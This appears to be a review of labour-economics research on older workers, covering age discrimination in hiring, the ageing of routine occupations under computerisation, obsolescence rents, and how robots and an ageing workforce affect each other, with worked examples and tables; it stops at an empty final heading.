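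This is strong evidence of discrimination in work that should suit older people. Secretaries were among the ten most age-friendly occupations in 2020, and retail was the second most age-friendly industry. If employers followed comparative advantage, we would expect older applicants to do relatively well in these jobs. Instead, the largest gap was in administrative work, though this may be partly because only women applied for it.

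Employers may discriminate because they dislike older workers or because they rely on stereotypes, such as the belief that older people struggle with new technology. Harvard Kennedy School's *Age, Women, and Hiring* calls these taste-based and statistical discrimination, respectively. An employer might also expect a 65-year-old to retire soon, even if their résumé is otherwise identical to a younger applicant's. In each case the employer judges the applicant by age group, and so may not hire someone who suits the job.

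US law forbids age discrimination against people aged 40 and over at organisations with 20 or more employees. Neumark and colleagues doubt that the law prevents much discrimination in hiring, because rejected applicants find it hard to bring a class action and the damages may be too small to interest a lawyer.

The experiment is less helpful in explaining who missed out on age-friendly jobs, because it found more discrimination against older women than older men, yet older women gained far more of these jobs. Older women may have gained them by staying in occupations that became more age-friendly, where hiring discrimination matters less. The experiment also covered only fairly low-skilled jobs, and its oldest applicants were close to retirement, so the gaps in the table are probably larger than a typical applicant in their fifties would face.

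### Which occupations hire people over 50

*How Job Options Narrow for Older Workers by Socioeconomic Status* (Rutledge, Sass and Ramos-Mercado, 2016) measures how quickly older jobseekers' options narrow. It uses the hiring ratio to identify "old-person" jobs, which account for at least twice as large a share of hires among older workers as among workers aged 30 to 49. Between 1996 and 2012, 3.6 percent of job-changers aged 50 to 54 went into these jobs, as did 12.6 percent of those aged 55 to 59 and 22.2 percent of those aged 60 to 64.

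The occupations most open to older people included tailoring, taxi driving, security work and demonstrating products in shops. Employers rarely hired them for occupations such as roofing, glazing, medical research and electrical technician work. Roofing and glazing fit the theory that older people are at a disadvantage in physical work. But after accounting for other characteristics, Rutledge and colleagues found that employers hired relatively more older people in occupations requiring more strength, the opposite of what we would expect from the age-friendliness index.

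Other results fit older workers' preferences better. Employers hired relatively more older people in occupations with more voluntary part-time work. Firms with fewer than 100 employees hired relatively fewer, possibly because the cost of insuring an older employee matters more to a small firm.

An occupation's existing age mix barely predicted the ages of the people it hired, after controlling for its other characteristics. This is consistent with Hutchens's finding that an occupation can employ many older people but rarely hire them.

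Men without a college education had the narrowest options. In 2008–2012, 16.3 percent of those aged 50 to 64 who changed jobs went into old-person occupations, compared with 8.9 percent of men with some college and 1.3 percent of women without college. Options had widened since the late 1990s for most groups, but not for men in their late fifties without a college education. Men without a college education were also the group that missed out on age-friendly jobs, which suggests that difficulty getting hired was part of the reason.

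These figures include only people who found work, so they probably understate the problem for men without college education, who are more likely to give up looking in their fifties. They also end in 2012. Job advertisements give a somewhat different view. PLANSPONSOR's *Job Opportunities Are Available to Older Workers* reports that the Center for Retirement Research studied a website for older jobseekers and found mostly full-time jobs in a wide range of occupations, but with lower pay and few benefits.

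### Employers who prefer the most productive applicants

Low pay in the jobs open to older people could be a sign of another obstacle, competition for better-paid jobs. Some employers share their profits with staff by paying more than they need to. These jobs attract many applicants, so the employer can choose the most productive, even if someone else has the comparative advantage.

Suppose an hour of desk work is worth $30 to an employer if a young worker does it and $27 if an older worker does. The young worker could instead earn $20 an hour lifting, and the older one only $12. If pay is negotiable, the older worker would take the desk job for a little over $12, leaving the employer almost $15. The young worker would want more than $20, leaving less than $10, so the employer hires the older worker. But if the job pays everyone $22, the older worker's willingness to accept less no longer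 helps. The employer keeps $8 from the young worker and $5 from the older one, so it hires the young worker.

The employer cares only about who produces more in the job, which contradicts comparative advantage. We would therefore expect younger graduates to get many of the well-paid age-friendly jobs, and older people to do better where employers have less reason to be selective.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that age-friendly occupations pay more, had larger pay rises between 1990 and 2020 and attracted a growing share of graduates. They call this evidence suggestive, and it can't support a much stronger claim. Graduates generally earn more because of their skills, so occupations that employ more of them would pay more even if no employer shared its profits. Nobody in this research measured applicants' productivity.

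Evidence is mixed on whether older people miss out on better-paid jobs because high pay makes employers more selective. Research reviewed by Rutledge and colleagues found that jobseekers aged 55 to 64 in 2005 were more likely to find work in growing industries and in industries that don't pay older workers much of a premium. The second result fits this explanation. Occupations that hire more older people also pay less, but Rutledge and colleagues found that this gap disappeared when they compared occupations with similar characteristics. Some of the gap should have remained if employers were keeping older people out of the better-paid occupations. Older applicants could still be losing out to younger ones at the best-paying employers within each occupation, which occupational averages can't show.

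## Why do occupations get older when computers shrink them?

When computers reduce the demand for workers in an occupation, most of its older workers stay and fewer young people enter, so its average age rises. The evidence for this is good in the United States and somewhat patchier in Europe. It is less clear why the older workers stay. Experience may have made them better at this work than at any other, or they may find it hard to leave.

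### Skills tied to one occupation

Autor and Dorn's explanation is that some skills are specific to one occupation. Suppose an experienced bookkeeper of 55 earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 in another occupation, where the experience counts for little. A 22-year-old could earn $18 as a trainee bookkeeper or $17 in a shop. If accounting software then cuts bookkeeping pay by 20 percent, the older bookkeeper stays and earns $24, but the 22-year-old chooses the shop because bookkeeping would pay only $14.40. The average age of bookkeepers rises even though pay falls by the same percentage for both workers.

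Employers add to the effect because they usually expand an occupation by hiring young people and shrink it by hiring fewer of them, as Autor and Dorn point out. Growing occupations should therefore get younger and shrinking ones older.

### The American test

Autor and Dorn tested this on their 330 US occupations, whose mean age rose by an average of 3.25 years between 1980 and 2005. The table shows how much more or less an occupation changed if its share of total employment fell by one percentage point, or if its work in 1980 was one standard deviation more routine than average.

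| Change from 1980 to 2005 | Lost one point of total employment | One standard deviation more routine | More routine, with the change in size held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | +0.78 years | +0.55 years | +0.50 years |
| Share aged 16–29 | −2.7 points | −1.5 points | −1.3 points |
| Share aged 30–54 | +2.0 points | +0.4 points (not clearly different from zero) | +0.3 points (not clearly different from zero) |
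| Share aged 55–64 | +0.7 points | +1.1 points | +1.0 points |

Losing one percentage point of total employment is a big fall for an occupation. The average share across the 330 occupations is only 0.3 percent, so most couldn't lose that much even if they disappeared.

Routine occupations lost young workers and gained workers aged 55 to 64. The share of workers in that older group rose by 0.8 percentage points in the average occupation, and by more than twice as much in one that was a standard deviation more routine. Middle-paid occupations, many of them routine, aged fastest. Those between the second and sixth tenths of the pay ranking aged by about four years, compared with two years for those at the top and bottom.

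The last column of the table shows that comparing occupations with the same change in size only reduces the effect from 0.55 to 0.50 years. If routine occupations aged because they shrank, this comparison should remove most of the effect. One reason it doesn't could be that the size measure misses declines in small occupations. An occupation that falls from 0.2 to 0.1 percent of employment has halved, but has lost only a tenth of a percentage point. Another possibility is that young people start to avoid an occupation before it shrinks.

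The timing is fairly consistent with computers being a cause. Hardware and software made up about 4 percent of US business investment for most of the 1970s, and that share then rose by about three-quarters of a percentage point a year until 2000. But Autor and Dorn attribute the decline of routine work to offshoring as well as computers, and their test can't separate the effects of the two.

### How much of the ageing does routine work explain?

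Autor and Dorn don't report an R-squared, but we can calculate one from their figures. In a regression with one explanatory variable, the correlation is the coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of that variable and divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Routine intensity has a standard deviation of 1, and the change in mean age has one of 1.99 years:

- correlation = 0.55 × 1 / 1.99 = 0.28
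- R-squared = 0.28² = 0.08

Routine intensity therefore explains about 8 percent of the differences in how fast occupations aged. The same calculation gives about 9 percent for the share aged 55 to 64 and 5 percent for the share aged 16 to 29. Judging by the published standard errors, routine intensity and the change in an occupation's size together explain about 11 or 12 percent of the change in mean age.

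The 8 percent is more than the 1 or 2 percent that the age-friendliness index explains, but the index's figure is for how old workforces were in 1990 rather than how much they aged. The 8 percent also includes every reason routine occupations aged faster, and comparative advantage is only one of them.

### Where the routine workers went

To see what replaced routine jobs, Autor and Dorn compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where people tend to both live and work. According to their working paper, routine occupations made up 27 percent of employment in a zone near the bottom of the range and 37 percent in one near the top. The table shows what that difference of ten percentage points meant for each age group over a decade. The figures are percentage points of the group's employment, and those of 0.4 or less are not clearly different from zero.

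| Education and type of job | 16–29 | 30–54 | 55–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some college: routine | −1.8 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Some college: high-paid, non-routine | +1.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Some college: low-paid, non-routine | +0.3 | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| No college: routine | −4.6 | −2.8 | −2.3 |
| No college: high-paid, non-routine | +0.4 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| No college: low-paid, non-routine | +4.2 | +3.7 | +4.2 |

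Among people with some college education, the young shifted into high-paid work and the old into low-paid work. People without college education shifted into low-paid work at every age, and the older ones also became less likely to hold high-paid jobs. Hourly pay was about 30 percent higher in the high-paid group than in routine jobs, and about 25 percent lower in the low-paid group. If those were the realistic alternatives, older workers had good reason to stay in routine jobs, while young workers with some college education could earn more by leaving.

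These figures don't follow individuals, however. People aged 55 to 64 in 2005 were in their thirties in 1980, and a 60-year-old cleaner in 2005 may never have had a routine job. Autor and Dorn acknowledge that they don't trace how generations move between occupations as they age.

The table also leaves out people without jobs, including many young people who would once have done routine work. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2016), in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, studied all Americans aged 20 to 64, whether or not they worked. The share of this group in routine jobs fell from 40.5 percent in 1979 to 31.2 percent in 2014.

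Men who hadn't finished high school and men under 50 with only a high school diploma account for 94 percent of the fall in routine manual work. Men in their twenties with only a diploma account for 31 percent of the fall. The share of these young men in routine manual jobs fell by 26 percentage points, while the share not working rose by 17 points and the share in non-routine manual jobs rose by 8. So many of them can't have turned down routine work for something better.

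Routine office work, including bookkeeping, declined from 1989. Cortes and colleagues find that women aged 20 to 49 with a high school diploma or some college education account for 62 percent of the fall in people's likelihood of doing this work, while women aged 50 to 64 with the same education account for only 5 percent. This supports the idea that bookkeeping has so many older workers partly because fewer young women became bookkeepers.

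Education also helps explain why these occupations have aged. Men in their twenties with a high school diploma or less made up 8.2 percent of the population in 1979 and 4.7 percent in 2014. Fewer young men would therefore have gone into factory work even without automation. Cortes and colleagues estimate that changes in the population's age, sex and education account for about a third of the fall in routine employment. In their model, automation alone explains only a fairly small part of the fall and of the accompanying rise in low-paid work and joblessness.

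### Europe

Lewandowski, Keister and colleagues (2017), in *Routine and Ageing?*, repeated the American test in 12 European countries, with about 100 occupations in each. Their version of routine task intensity compares routine tasks with analytical and interpersonal ones. It averages −0.30 for managers and professionals, 0.56 for clerks and service workers, and 1.08 for craft workers, machine operators and labourers.

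The table shows how occupations changed between 1998 and 2010 for each additional unit of routine intensity, after accounting for their change in size. Figures in brackets are not clearly different from zero at the 10 percent level.

| Country | Mean age (years) | Share aged 15–24 (points) | Share aged 25–44 (points) | Share aged 45–64 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | +1.49 | −2 | −4 | +7 |
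| Hungary | +1.48 | −4 | (+1) | +3 |
| Czechia | +1.08 | −3 | (−2) | +4 |
| Denmark | +1.08 | (−1) | −5 | +6 |
| Belgium | +0.74 | −1 | −3 | +4 |
| Spain | +0.63 | −6 | +6 | (0) |
| United Kingdom | (+0.55) | −1 | (−1) | +2 |
| Germany | +0.54 | (0) | −4 | +4 |
| Estonia | (+0.31) | (−1) | (+1) | (+1) |
| Sweden | (+0.18) | (0) | −2 | +2 |
| Greece | (+0.16) | −4 | +6 | −2 |
| Austria | −0.82 | (+1) | (+2) | −3 |

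Routine occupations aged faster in seven countries. Lewandowski and colleagues report no relationship in Austria, but routine occupations there aged more slowly, and the result is significant at the 10 percent level, as is the Spanish one. When they pooled all the countries and extended the period to 2015, each additional unit of routine intensity was associated with 0.83 years of extra ageing. At that rate, machine operators and similar workers would have aged about 1.1 years more than managers and professionals.

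An occupation's mean age can rise through different changes in its age mix. In Spain, routine occupations lost workers under 25 and gained workers aged 25 to 44, so they aged without gaining older workers. In Germany, the under-25 share didn't change, but the share aged 25 to 44 fell and the share aged 45 to 64 rose. The German pattern could come from existing workers getting older, if employers hired too few people in their twenties and thirties to replace those who turned 45.

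The choice of age groups affects this result. In an April 2017 version of their paper, Lewandowski and colleagues started the oldest group at 55 instead of 45, and that group's share clearly rose with routine intensity only in Czechia and Poland. Much of the increase in the later version may therefore be among people aged 45 to 54.

There is little sign that older Europeans moved into routine work in large numbers. Between 1998–2000 and 2013–2015, the share of people aged 55 to 64 with a job rose by 14.2 percentage points on average, probably in large part because of pension reforms. Only 1.1 of those points were in the most routine quarter of jobs. Among people aged 25 to 34, employment in those jobs fell by 6.5 points.

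The link between shrinking and ageing is weaker in Europe than in the United States. Shrinking occupations aged faster than growing ones in Czechia, Estonia, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but more slowly in Austria, Denmark and Poland. Routine intensity and change in size together explain 3 to 16 percent of the differences in ageing between occupations within each country, in line with the estimate for the United States.

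Some young people probably lost routine jobs, as well as failing to get them. In Belgium and the United Kingdom, and by 2013–2015 in Germany and Hungary, routine work raised the risk of unemployment more for younger workers than for older ones. These estimates cover only people who had worked before, so school-leavers who never found a job can't explain them. Greece was the exception, with the largest increase in risk among the oldest workers. The published version, *Ageing of routine jobs in Europe* (Lewandowski, Keister and colleagues, 2020), reports that the risk linked to routine work rose more in countries where investment in information technology grew quickly, which makes it more likely that computers were part of the cause.

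### When change has to wait for a new generation

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, argue that who fills growing occupations depends on the skills the new work needs. Workers of all ages move into work that needs skills much like those they already have, but when the skills are very different, older workers stay in declining occupations and the economy adjusts only as new generations start work.

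In their model, workers choose between jobs that use the new technology and jobs that don't. A generation's supply of labour to the new jobs, relative to the old ones, changes as follows:

- change in relative labour supply = η × change in relative pay now + ψ × change in the future relative pay expected on entering work

Every generation responds to current pay, but only a generation that starts work after the technology arrives can choose its skills with the new pay in mind. η depends on comparative advantage. If most workers are nearly as good at the new work as at the old, a small pay rise attracts many of them and η is high. If most are much better at one than the other, η is close to zero, so few older workers move, pay in the new jobs jumps, and young people have more reason to train for them.

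Adão and colleagues tested this on American men by comparing the spread of electricity and assembly lines after 1900 with the spread of information technology after 1980. In each period, they measured an occupation's exposure to the new technology through the industries that employed its workers.

After 1900, employment quickly shifted towards the occupations most tied to manufacturing. Over forty years, this shift was only 21 percent larger among men aged 16 to 29 than among men aged 30 to 64. After 1980, pay in the occupations most tied to information technology rose within a decade, but their share of employment grew only after 2000. The employment shift was 124 percent larger among the younger men and not clearly different from zero among the older men.

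To compare the skills involved, they divided each occupation's work into manual, routine and cognitive tasks and measured the distance between occupations:

- distance = sum over the three tasks of x × ln(x / y)

Here x is a task's share of the work in one occupation and y is its share in the other. Suppose a labourer's work is 60 percent manual, 30 percent routine and 10 percent cognitive. The distance to a machinist whose shares are 50, 40 and 10 percent is about 0.02. The distance to a programmer whose shares are 10, 20 and 70 percent is about 1.0. Occupations that relied on information technology in 1980 were much further from other work than manufacturing occupations were in 1900. However, data on tasks in 1900 are lacking, so the comparison assumes that occupations ranked in much the same order then as in 1980.

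Adão and colleagues also considered whether young workers moved because they were better at using computers. That explanation is less likely because German data show that older and younger workers in similarly exposed occupations used computers and the internet about equally, and because exposure had a similar effect on both groups' pay in the United States.

Their study is about occupations that grew, but it implies that the occupations left behind should age if only young people go elsewhere. Comparative advantage in the model doesn't depend on experience, because people choose their skills when they start work and don't become more specialised later. A 50-year-old in the wrong occupation is there because they chose their skills before anyone knew about the new technology.

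### Extra pay for a job that may disappear

Young people may avoid an occupation even while its pay is rising. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies occupations that workers expect a new technology to replace, though nobody knows when. A young entrant risks being stuck in the occupation when demand collapses. Fewer young people therefore enter, so employers have to pay more. The economists call this extra pay an obsolescence rent.

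Suppose a 25-year-old can choose between a safe job that pays $28 an hour throughout a career and an occupation threatened by a machine. There is an even chance that the machine will have cut the threatened occupation's pay to $16 by the second half of that career. If the worker cannot change occupation later, the threatened occupation has to pay $32 before any cut to match the safe job. Expected pay in the second half is then $24 (the average of $32 and $16), which makes the average over the whole career $28. The extra $4 an hour is the rent, and a 60-year-old who plans to retire before the machine arrives can earn it without taking the risk.

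The theory therefore makes two predictions that don't follow from Autor and Dorn's account. Pay should rise before the technology arrives and fall afterwards, and older people from other occupations should become more willing to enter.

Cavounidis and colleagues tested these predictions on teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. The United States had about 10,000 registered motor trucks in 1910, just over a million in 1920 and 3.5 million in 1929. The number of teamsters fell from 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920 and 178,000 in 1930.

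The economists linked individual census records to see who became a teamster and who stayed one. Men who were 20 in 1910 were about 66 percent as likely to become teamsters within ten years as men who were 20 in 1900. Young teamsters were about 80 percent as likely to stay in the occupation as before. But the oldest men were more likely than before to enter the occupation and to stay in it. General labourers, the comparison group, showed a much weaker pattern.

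Pay also fits the prediction, though the evidence is weaker. Teamsters' union wages in five cities rose 8.1 percent relative to similar trades from 1913–1916 to 1919, then fell 19.8 percent in a single year. The rise is only marginally distinguishable from zero, and it began in 1917, when the war could also have increased demand for haulage. Cavounidis and colleagues reply that rail tonnage was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919. This is somewhat reassuring, but rail freight is an imperfect guide to local deliveries.

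A modern test used Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to eliminate each occupation by 2030. To exclude occupations that computers had already hit, it covered 152 that grew between 2005 and 2013 and didn't shrink by more than 18 percent in the following six years. An occupation rated certain to be eliminated had employment growth about 2 percentage points a year slower from 2005 to 2019 than one rated at no risk. Its weekly earnings rose by about 3 percent more over the period, and its mean age rose by about 0.8 years more.

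A simple fall in demand should have lowered earnings, so this is good evidence that workers were holding back. However, the earnings result is less robust than the ageing one. After accounting for workers' age, education and other characteristics, it is no longer clearly different from zero for the full period, though it is larger and clearer for 2013 to 2019. Workers were also not asked what they expected. Among truck drivers, whom self-driving vehicles may replace, entry fell most at ages 30 to 45. It hardly fell among people under 30 relative to similar occupations, although they have the most to lose.

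### Experience or inertia?

The older bookkeeper who stays for $24 an hour has a comparative advantage acquired through experience. Another might stay because of inertia, meaning obstacles to leaving that are unrelated to skill at bookkeeping, such as a pension tied to the employer, age discrimination elsewhere, or too few working years left to repay the cost of retraining. Both bookkeepers have the same effect on the occupation's age mix.

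The table sets out what each explanation implies for pay and entry.

| Why the occupation ages | Pay in the occupation | Older people entering from elsewhere | Pay of older workers who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience is worth most there | Falls with demand | Few | Falls, and stays lower |
| Leaving is difficult | Falls with demand | Few | Need not fall once they have moved |
| Workers expect obsolescence | Rises first, then falls | More than before | Depends on their skills |

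Average pay in an occupation can therefore help to identify an obsolescence rent, but separating experience from inertia requires data on individuals' pay. The most useful data would be on older workers who lost their jobs because their employer closed, since they didn't choose to leave. If their experience is specific to the occupation, those who find the same work at another employer should keep most of their pay, while those who change occupation should lose a lot. If both groups lose about the same amount, their old pay probably depended on seniority with one employer.

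Even this comparison has a weakness, because discrimination can also push older people who change occupation into badly paid jobs. The main studies of ageing occupations can't make the comparison, because Autor and Dorn don't follow individuals and Lewandowski and colleagues had no precise wage data. But Koca's German estimates suggest that specialised workers lose more by leaving their occupation than generalists do, so experience probably accounts for part of the ageing.

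Evidence on teamsters suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Driving a motor truck drew on things teamsters already knew, such as the city's streets and how to load and unload goods, and older teamsters should have known these at least as well as younger ones. Yet of the teamsters who left for other work in the 1920s, 12.8 percent of those aged 26 to 35 became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 4.9 percent of those aged 56 to 65. The older men more often became labourers or farmers. They may have had too little time left to make learning to drive worthwhile, or employers may have preferred younger drivers.

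The older men who became teamsters in the 1910s don't fit either explanation. They had no recent experience of the work to protect, and inertia would have kept them where they were. Their advantage was that they had few working years left, so a job without a future was less risky for them. This is a comparative advantage of age in the broad sense, but it doesn't depend on ability and lasts only until the new technology arrives.

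Comparative advantage acquired through experience probably explains only a modest part of why some occupations aged faster than others. Even if it explained the whole link between routine work and ageing, it would account for about 8 percent of the differences in ageing between American occupations from 1980 to 2005. Its actual contribution through this link is probably smaller, because some older workers stayed through inertia and much of the ageing came from young people not entering these occupations.

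## How do robots and an ageing workforce affect each other?

An ageing workforce leads manufacturers to install robots, and robots can make an industry's workforce older by reducing the number of young people who join it. The evidence for the first effect is fairly strong. The second appears in American industries and German regions, but German factories that adopt robots hire more young people.

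### Why ageing leads to more robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, start from an extreme version of the desk and lifting example. Middle-aged workers, a group that here includes the young, do all the manual production work. Older workers do all the supporting work. The model then has four steps:

1. The population ages, so production workers become scarce relative to support workers.
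2. Pay rises in production and falls in support work.
3. Firms use a machine for a task when W / A > P, where W is the production wage, A is a worker's output relative to a machine's, and P is the cost of renting the machine.
4. Higher production wages also make new machines more profitable to invent, so machines become able to do more tasks.

Suppose a robot that welds as much as one person costs $25 an hour. A firm that pays its welders $24 has no reason to use it. If ageing causes a shortage of welders and raises their pay to $28, the robot saves $3 an hour, or 11 percent. The robots then limit the rise in welders' pay, but in the model they never push pay below its level before the population aged.

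Acemoglu and Restrepo support their starting assumption with US census data from 1990 to 2008. The ratio of blue-collar production workers to white-collar and service workers drops sharply from about age 50 or 55. Other countries show a similar pattern.

They interpret this as comparative advantage, but survivor selection would produce the same pattern, since a machinist who retires at 58 also lowers the ratio. The difference hardly matters for their argument, because firms run short of production workers whether older people are worse at the work, dislike it or have retired from it.

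### The evidence from 60 countries

To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the pace of ageing in 60 countries with the number of industrial robots each country added between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They included forecasts because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one has to think about its future workforce.

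In the main estimate, a country whose ratio rose by an extra 0.2, roughly the difference in ageing between Germany and the United States, added 0.15 more robots per thousand industrial workers each year. Over the whole period, this adds up to about three robots per thousand workers, half the gap in robot adoption between the two countries.

Robots might also affect ageing, for example if young people emigrate when factories automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birth rates from 1950 to 1984, which robots adopted decades later could not have influenced, to predict how fast each country would age. The estimated effect of ageing on robot adoption is slightly larger with these predictions than with actual ageing.

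Two other results make it less likely that some general feature of ageing countries explains the link between ageing and robot adoption. Ageing between 1950 and 1990 doesn't predict robot adoption after 1993. Countries that aged faster also imported more of most kinds of automatic industrial machinery, but not more computers or manually operated machine tools.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's introduction attributes close to half of the variation between countries in the adoption of robots and similar machines to ageing. Their detailed results are more varied:

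| Measure | Share of variation between countries that ageing explains |
|---|---|
| Robots installed | 35% |
| Robot imports | Over 20% |
| Robotics patents | 35% |
| Robot exports | About 50% |

Ageing accounts for half of the variation between countries only for robot exports, which reflect where companies develop robots more than where factories use them. For robot adoption, the share is about a third. After controlling for world regions, the partial R-squared of ageing is 30 percent, which is still large for a single variable.

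The evidence within the United States is weaker. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no local counts of robots, so they looked at which of 722 commuting zones had robot integrators, companies that install and maintain robots. Using past birth rates to predict ageing, they estimate that a ten-point larger rise in the age ratio makes a zone 6.5 percentage points more likely to have an integrator, compared with an average of 20 percent. A direct comparison gives only 1.5 points. Migration could explain the difference, because young people move to places with good jobs, but the American result still depends heavily on the birth-rate method.

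### Exposure is not always an outside shock

Ageing affects how many robots firms adopt, which makes it harder to measure how robots affect the age mix of the workforce. If a study finds older workforces where there are more robots, the robots may have kept young people out, or a shortage of young production workers may have led firms to adopt robots. Researchers usually try to rule out the second explanation by treating exposure to robots as an outside shock that would have happened whatever the local workforce looked like.

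*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) uses a common version of this approach to predict the exposure of 402 German regions to robots from the industries each region had in 1994. If car makers across Germany added 100 robots per thousand workers, a region with a fifth of its workers in car making would get a predicted increase of 20 robots per thousand workers from that industry, regardless of how many its own factories added. The paper then uses robot adoption in the same industries in seven other European countries to isolate the part of the increase that didn't come from conditions in Germany.

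This deals with a local shortage of welders in Bavaria, but not a Europe-wide one. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that ageing raises robot adoption most in industries that rely on middle-aged workers. If the age ratio rises by ten points, manufacturers of chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals install an extra 0.25 robots per thousand workers each year, compared with 0.05 in textiles. Ageing could therefore push the same industries to automate in all eight countries at once. Dauth and colleagues control for the share of workers aged 50 and over in each region, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

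Treating exposure to robots as an outside shock is easier to defend for the United States. Germany and Japan produced over 80 percent of the robots installed worldwide in 2017, according to figures that Acemoglu and Restrepo cite. An American factory can therefore buy robots that exist partly because Germany and Japan were ageing. But whether it buys them may still depend on how hard it is to find workers locally.

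Why a country adopts robots also affects what they do to wages. In an extension of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots that a country develops because it is ageing don't lower wages there, but the same robots can lower wages and employment in a country that imports the technology. If robots did little harm to German workers, that may be partly because they took jobs that employers struggled to fill, so other countries may not see the same result.

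### When robots take the junior tasks

Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) explain in *Immiserizing Automation* how robots could make an industry's workforce older. In their model, people work for two periods and choose between two careers. In one, only people who did junior tasks when young can do senior tasks later. The other needs no experience and pays the same in both periods.

Output in the career with a ladder depends on senior work, S, and on junior work by people, J, or machines, k:

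- output = S^α × (J + k)^(1 − α)

The exponent α measures how important senior work is, and the economists assume it is above one half, so that experience pays. If χ is the cost of getting a machine to do one unit of junior work, long-run wages are:

- junior wage = 1 − α or χ, whichever is lower
- senior wage = α × ((1 − α) / junior wage)^((1 − α) / α)

Once a machine is cheaper than a junior worker, junior pay cannot exceed the machine's cost. Senior pay rises because cheaper junior work makes each senior worker more productive.

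With α = 2/3, the junior wage is 1/3 and the senior wage is 2/3 before automation. Suppose that, at those rates, a worker earns $30,000 a year as a junior and $60,000 as a senior. If a machine can do junior work for 10 percent less, junior pay falls to $27,000 and senior pay rises to $60,000 × (1/0.9)^½, or about $63,250.

To compare careers, suppose a dollar in the second half of working life is worth 50 cents in the first half, which corresponds to an annual interest rate of about 3.5 percent over 20 years.

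| | Ladder, before | Ladder, after | Flat career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when young | $30,000 | $27,000 | $40,000 |
| Pay when older | $60,000 | $63,250 | $40,000 |
| Average pay | $45,000 | $45,100 | $40,000 |
| Value at the start of the career | $60,000 | $58,600 | $60,000 |

Before automation, the two careers are equally attractive to this worker. Afterwards the flat career is better, even though average pay on the ladder has risen slightly. Workers in the model earn what they produce, so each person who switches produces about $5,000 a year less over a career. If enough people switch, automation lowers the economy's long-run output even though it makes production cheaper, which is what "immiserizing" means here.

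The result depends on machines being only slightly cheaper than people. When the savings are large, the extra output from automation outweighs the loss from people choosing other careers, though entrants may have to wait longer to benefit. In this example, with the interest rate held fixed, machines would have to cut the cost of junior work by about 62 percent for the ladder to be worth as much to a new entrant as it was before automation.

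Automation here lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. People who are already senior gain at once, because they get the higher pay without having had the lower junior pay. They stay while fewer young people enter, so the occupation ages. In the simple Roy model, by contrast, cutting pay equally for every age group would leave the relative odds unchanged.

In the model, this ageing is temporary. Suppose an industry has 100 juniors and 100 seniors, and automation permanently cuts entry to 90 workers per period. In the next period there are 90 juniors and 100 seniors, so seniors make up 53 percent of the workforce. One period later there are 90 of each, so the share is back to 50 percent, but the industry remains smaller. Since each period represents about 20 years, the ageing could last for much of a career.

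If machines took over senior tasks instead, junior pay would rise, more young people would enter and the industry would become younger for a time.

### Junior bias in American industries

Asriyan and colleagues tested the model by measuring junior bias, which is how much automation in an industry affects the tasks done by its younger workers. They calculated the correlation between workers' ages and their occupations' exposure to robots within each industry in 1980, then reversed its sign. The exposure scores come from Garg and colleagues' *Global Automation Atlas*.

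Suppose half the workers in each of two industries have an exposure of 0.4 and the other half have none. In the first industry, the exposed workers are all 25 and the others are all 50, so its junior bias is 1. In the second, the ages are reversed, so its junior bias is −1. Both industries have an average exposure of 0.2, so they would look identical in a study that used only the average.

The economists followed industries from 1970 to 2020 and compared those with similar overall exposure. After 1980, an industry with a junior bias one standard deviation higher lost about 10 percent more employment. The average age of its workers rose more, as did the yearly pay growth of individual workers who stayed in it. All three results match the model.

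The effect on age is small. The scale of the age chart ends at a 2 percent increase in average age, which is 0.8 years for an industry whose workers average 40. The scale of the pay growth chart ends at one percentage point a year.

We can use the limit on the rise in average age to estimate how old the missing workers were. If an industry with an average age of 40 lost a tenth of its workers and all of them were 25, the average would rise by 1.7 years, which is above the limit from the chart. The missing workers must therefore have been at least 33 on average. That is plausible over such a long period, because someone who decided against factory work at 20 in 1985 would have been 45 in 2010.

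Measuring junior bias in 1980 helps guard against reverse causation, since later ageing can't change it. But industries where young people did the most physical work in 1980 may have lost young workers for other reasons, such as the falling population share of less educated young men that Cortes and colleagues found. The employment result holds with other measures of junior bias, another set of robot scores and a 1990 starting point, but Asriyan and colleagues don't report the same checks for the age result.

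Their simulation of the whole economy is less convincing. It assumes that robots can do 21 percent of junior tasks and 6 percent of senior ones, at a saving of 30 percent. In the simulation, robots push 4.5 percent of people out of the labour force. The actual share of men aged 20 to 59 outside the labour force rose by 4.6 percentage points between 1980 and 2019, which would leave almost no room for causes other than robots. The economists themselves call the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

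### Young entrants in Germany

Using employment records, Dauth and colleagues found that robots had no clear effect on total employment in German regions between 1994 and 2014. Manufacturing lost jobs, but new jobs in services made up for them.

Most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labour market, who started their careers in services instead of manufacturing. People already in manufacturing stayed longer at the same plant, often in a new and better-paid role.

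The 2018 working paper of *Adjusting to Robots*, by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs. It attributed the loss solely to fewer new jobs for young entrants, whereas the 2021 version says that young entrants bore most of it.

Two of the five flows therefore changed at once, as manufacturing plants hired fewer young workers and existing workers left their plants less often. Both changes make the manufacturing workforce older. The service workforce probably became younger, or aged more slowly, because the young entrants went there instead.

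In Asriyan and colleagues' model, young people avoid the industry because it pays them less at first. The German case differs somewhat, because employers had reasons to keep their existing workers. The 2018 research mentions retraining within firms and the legal cost of dismissals. But young people in regions with more robots also chose university over vocational training more often, which suggests that some were avoiding factory careers and not only failing to get in.

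### Who loses pay when machines arrive?

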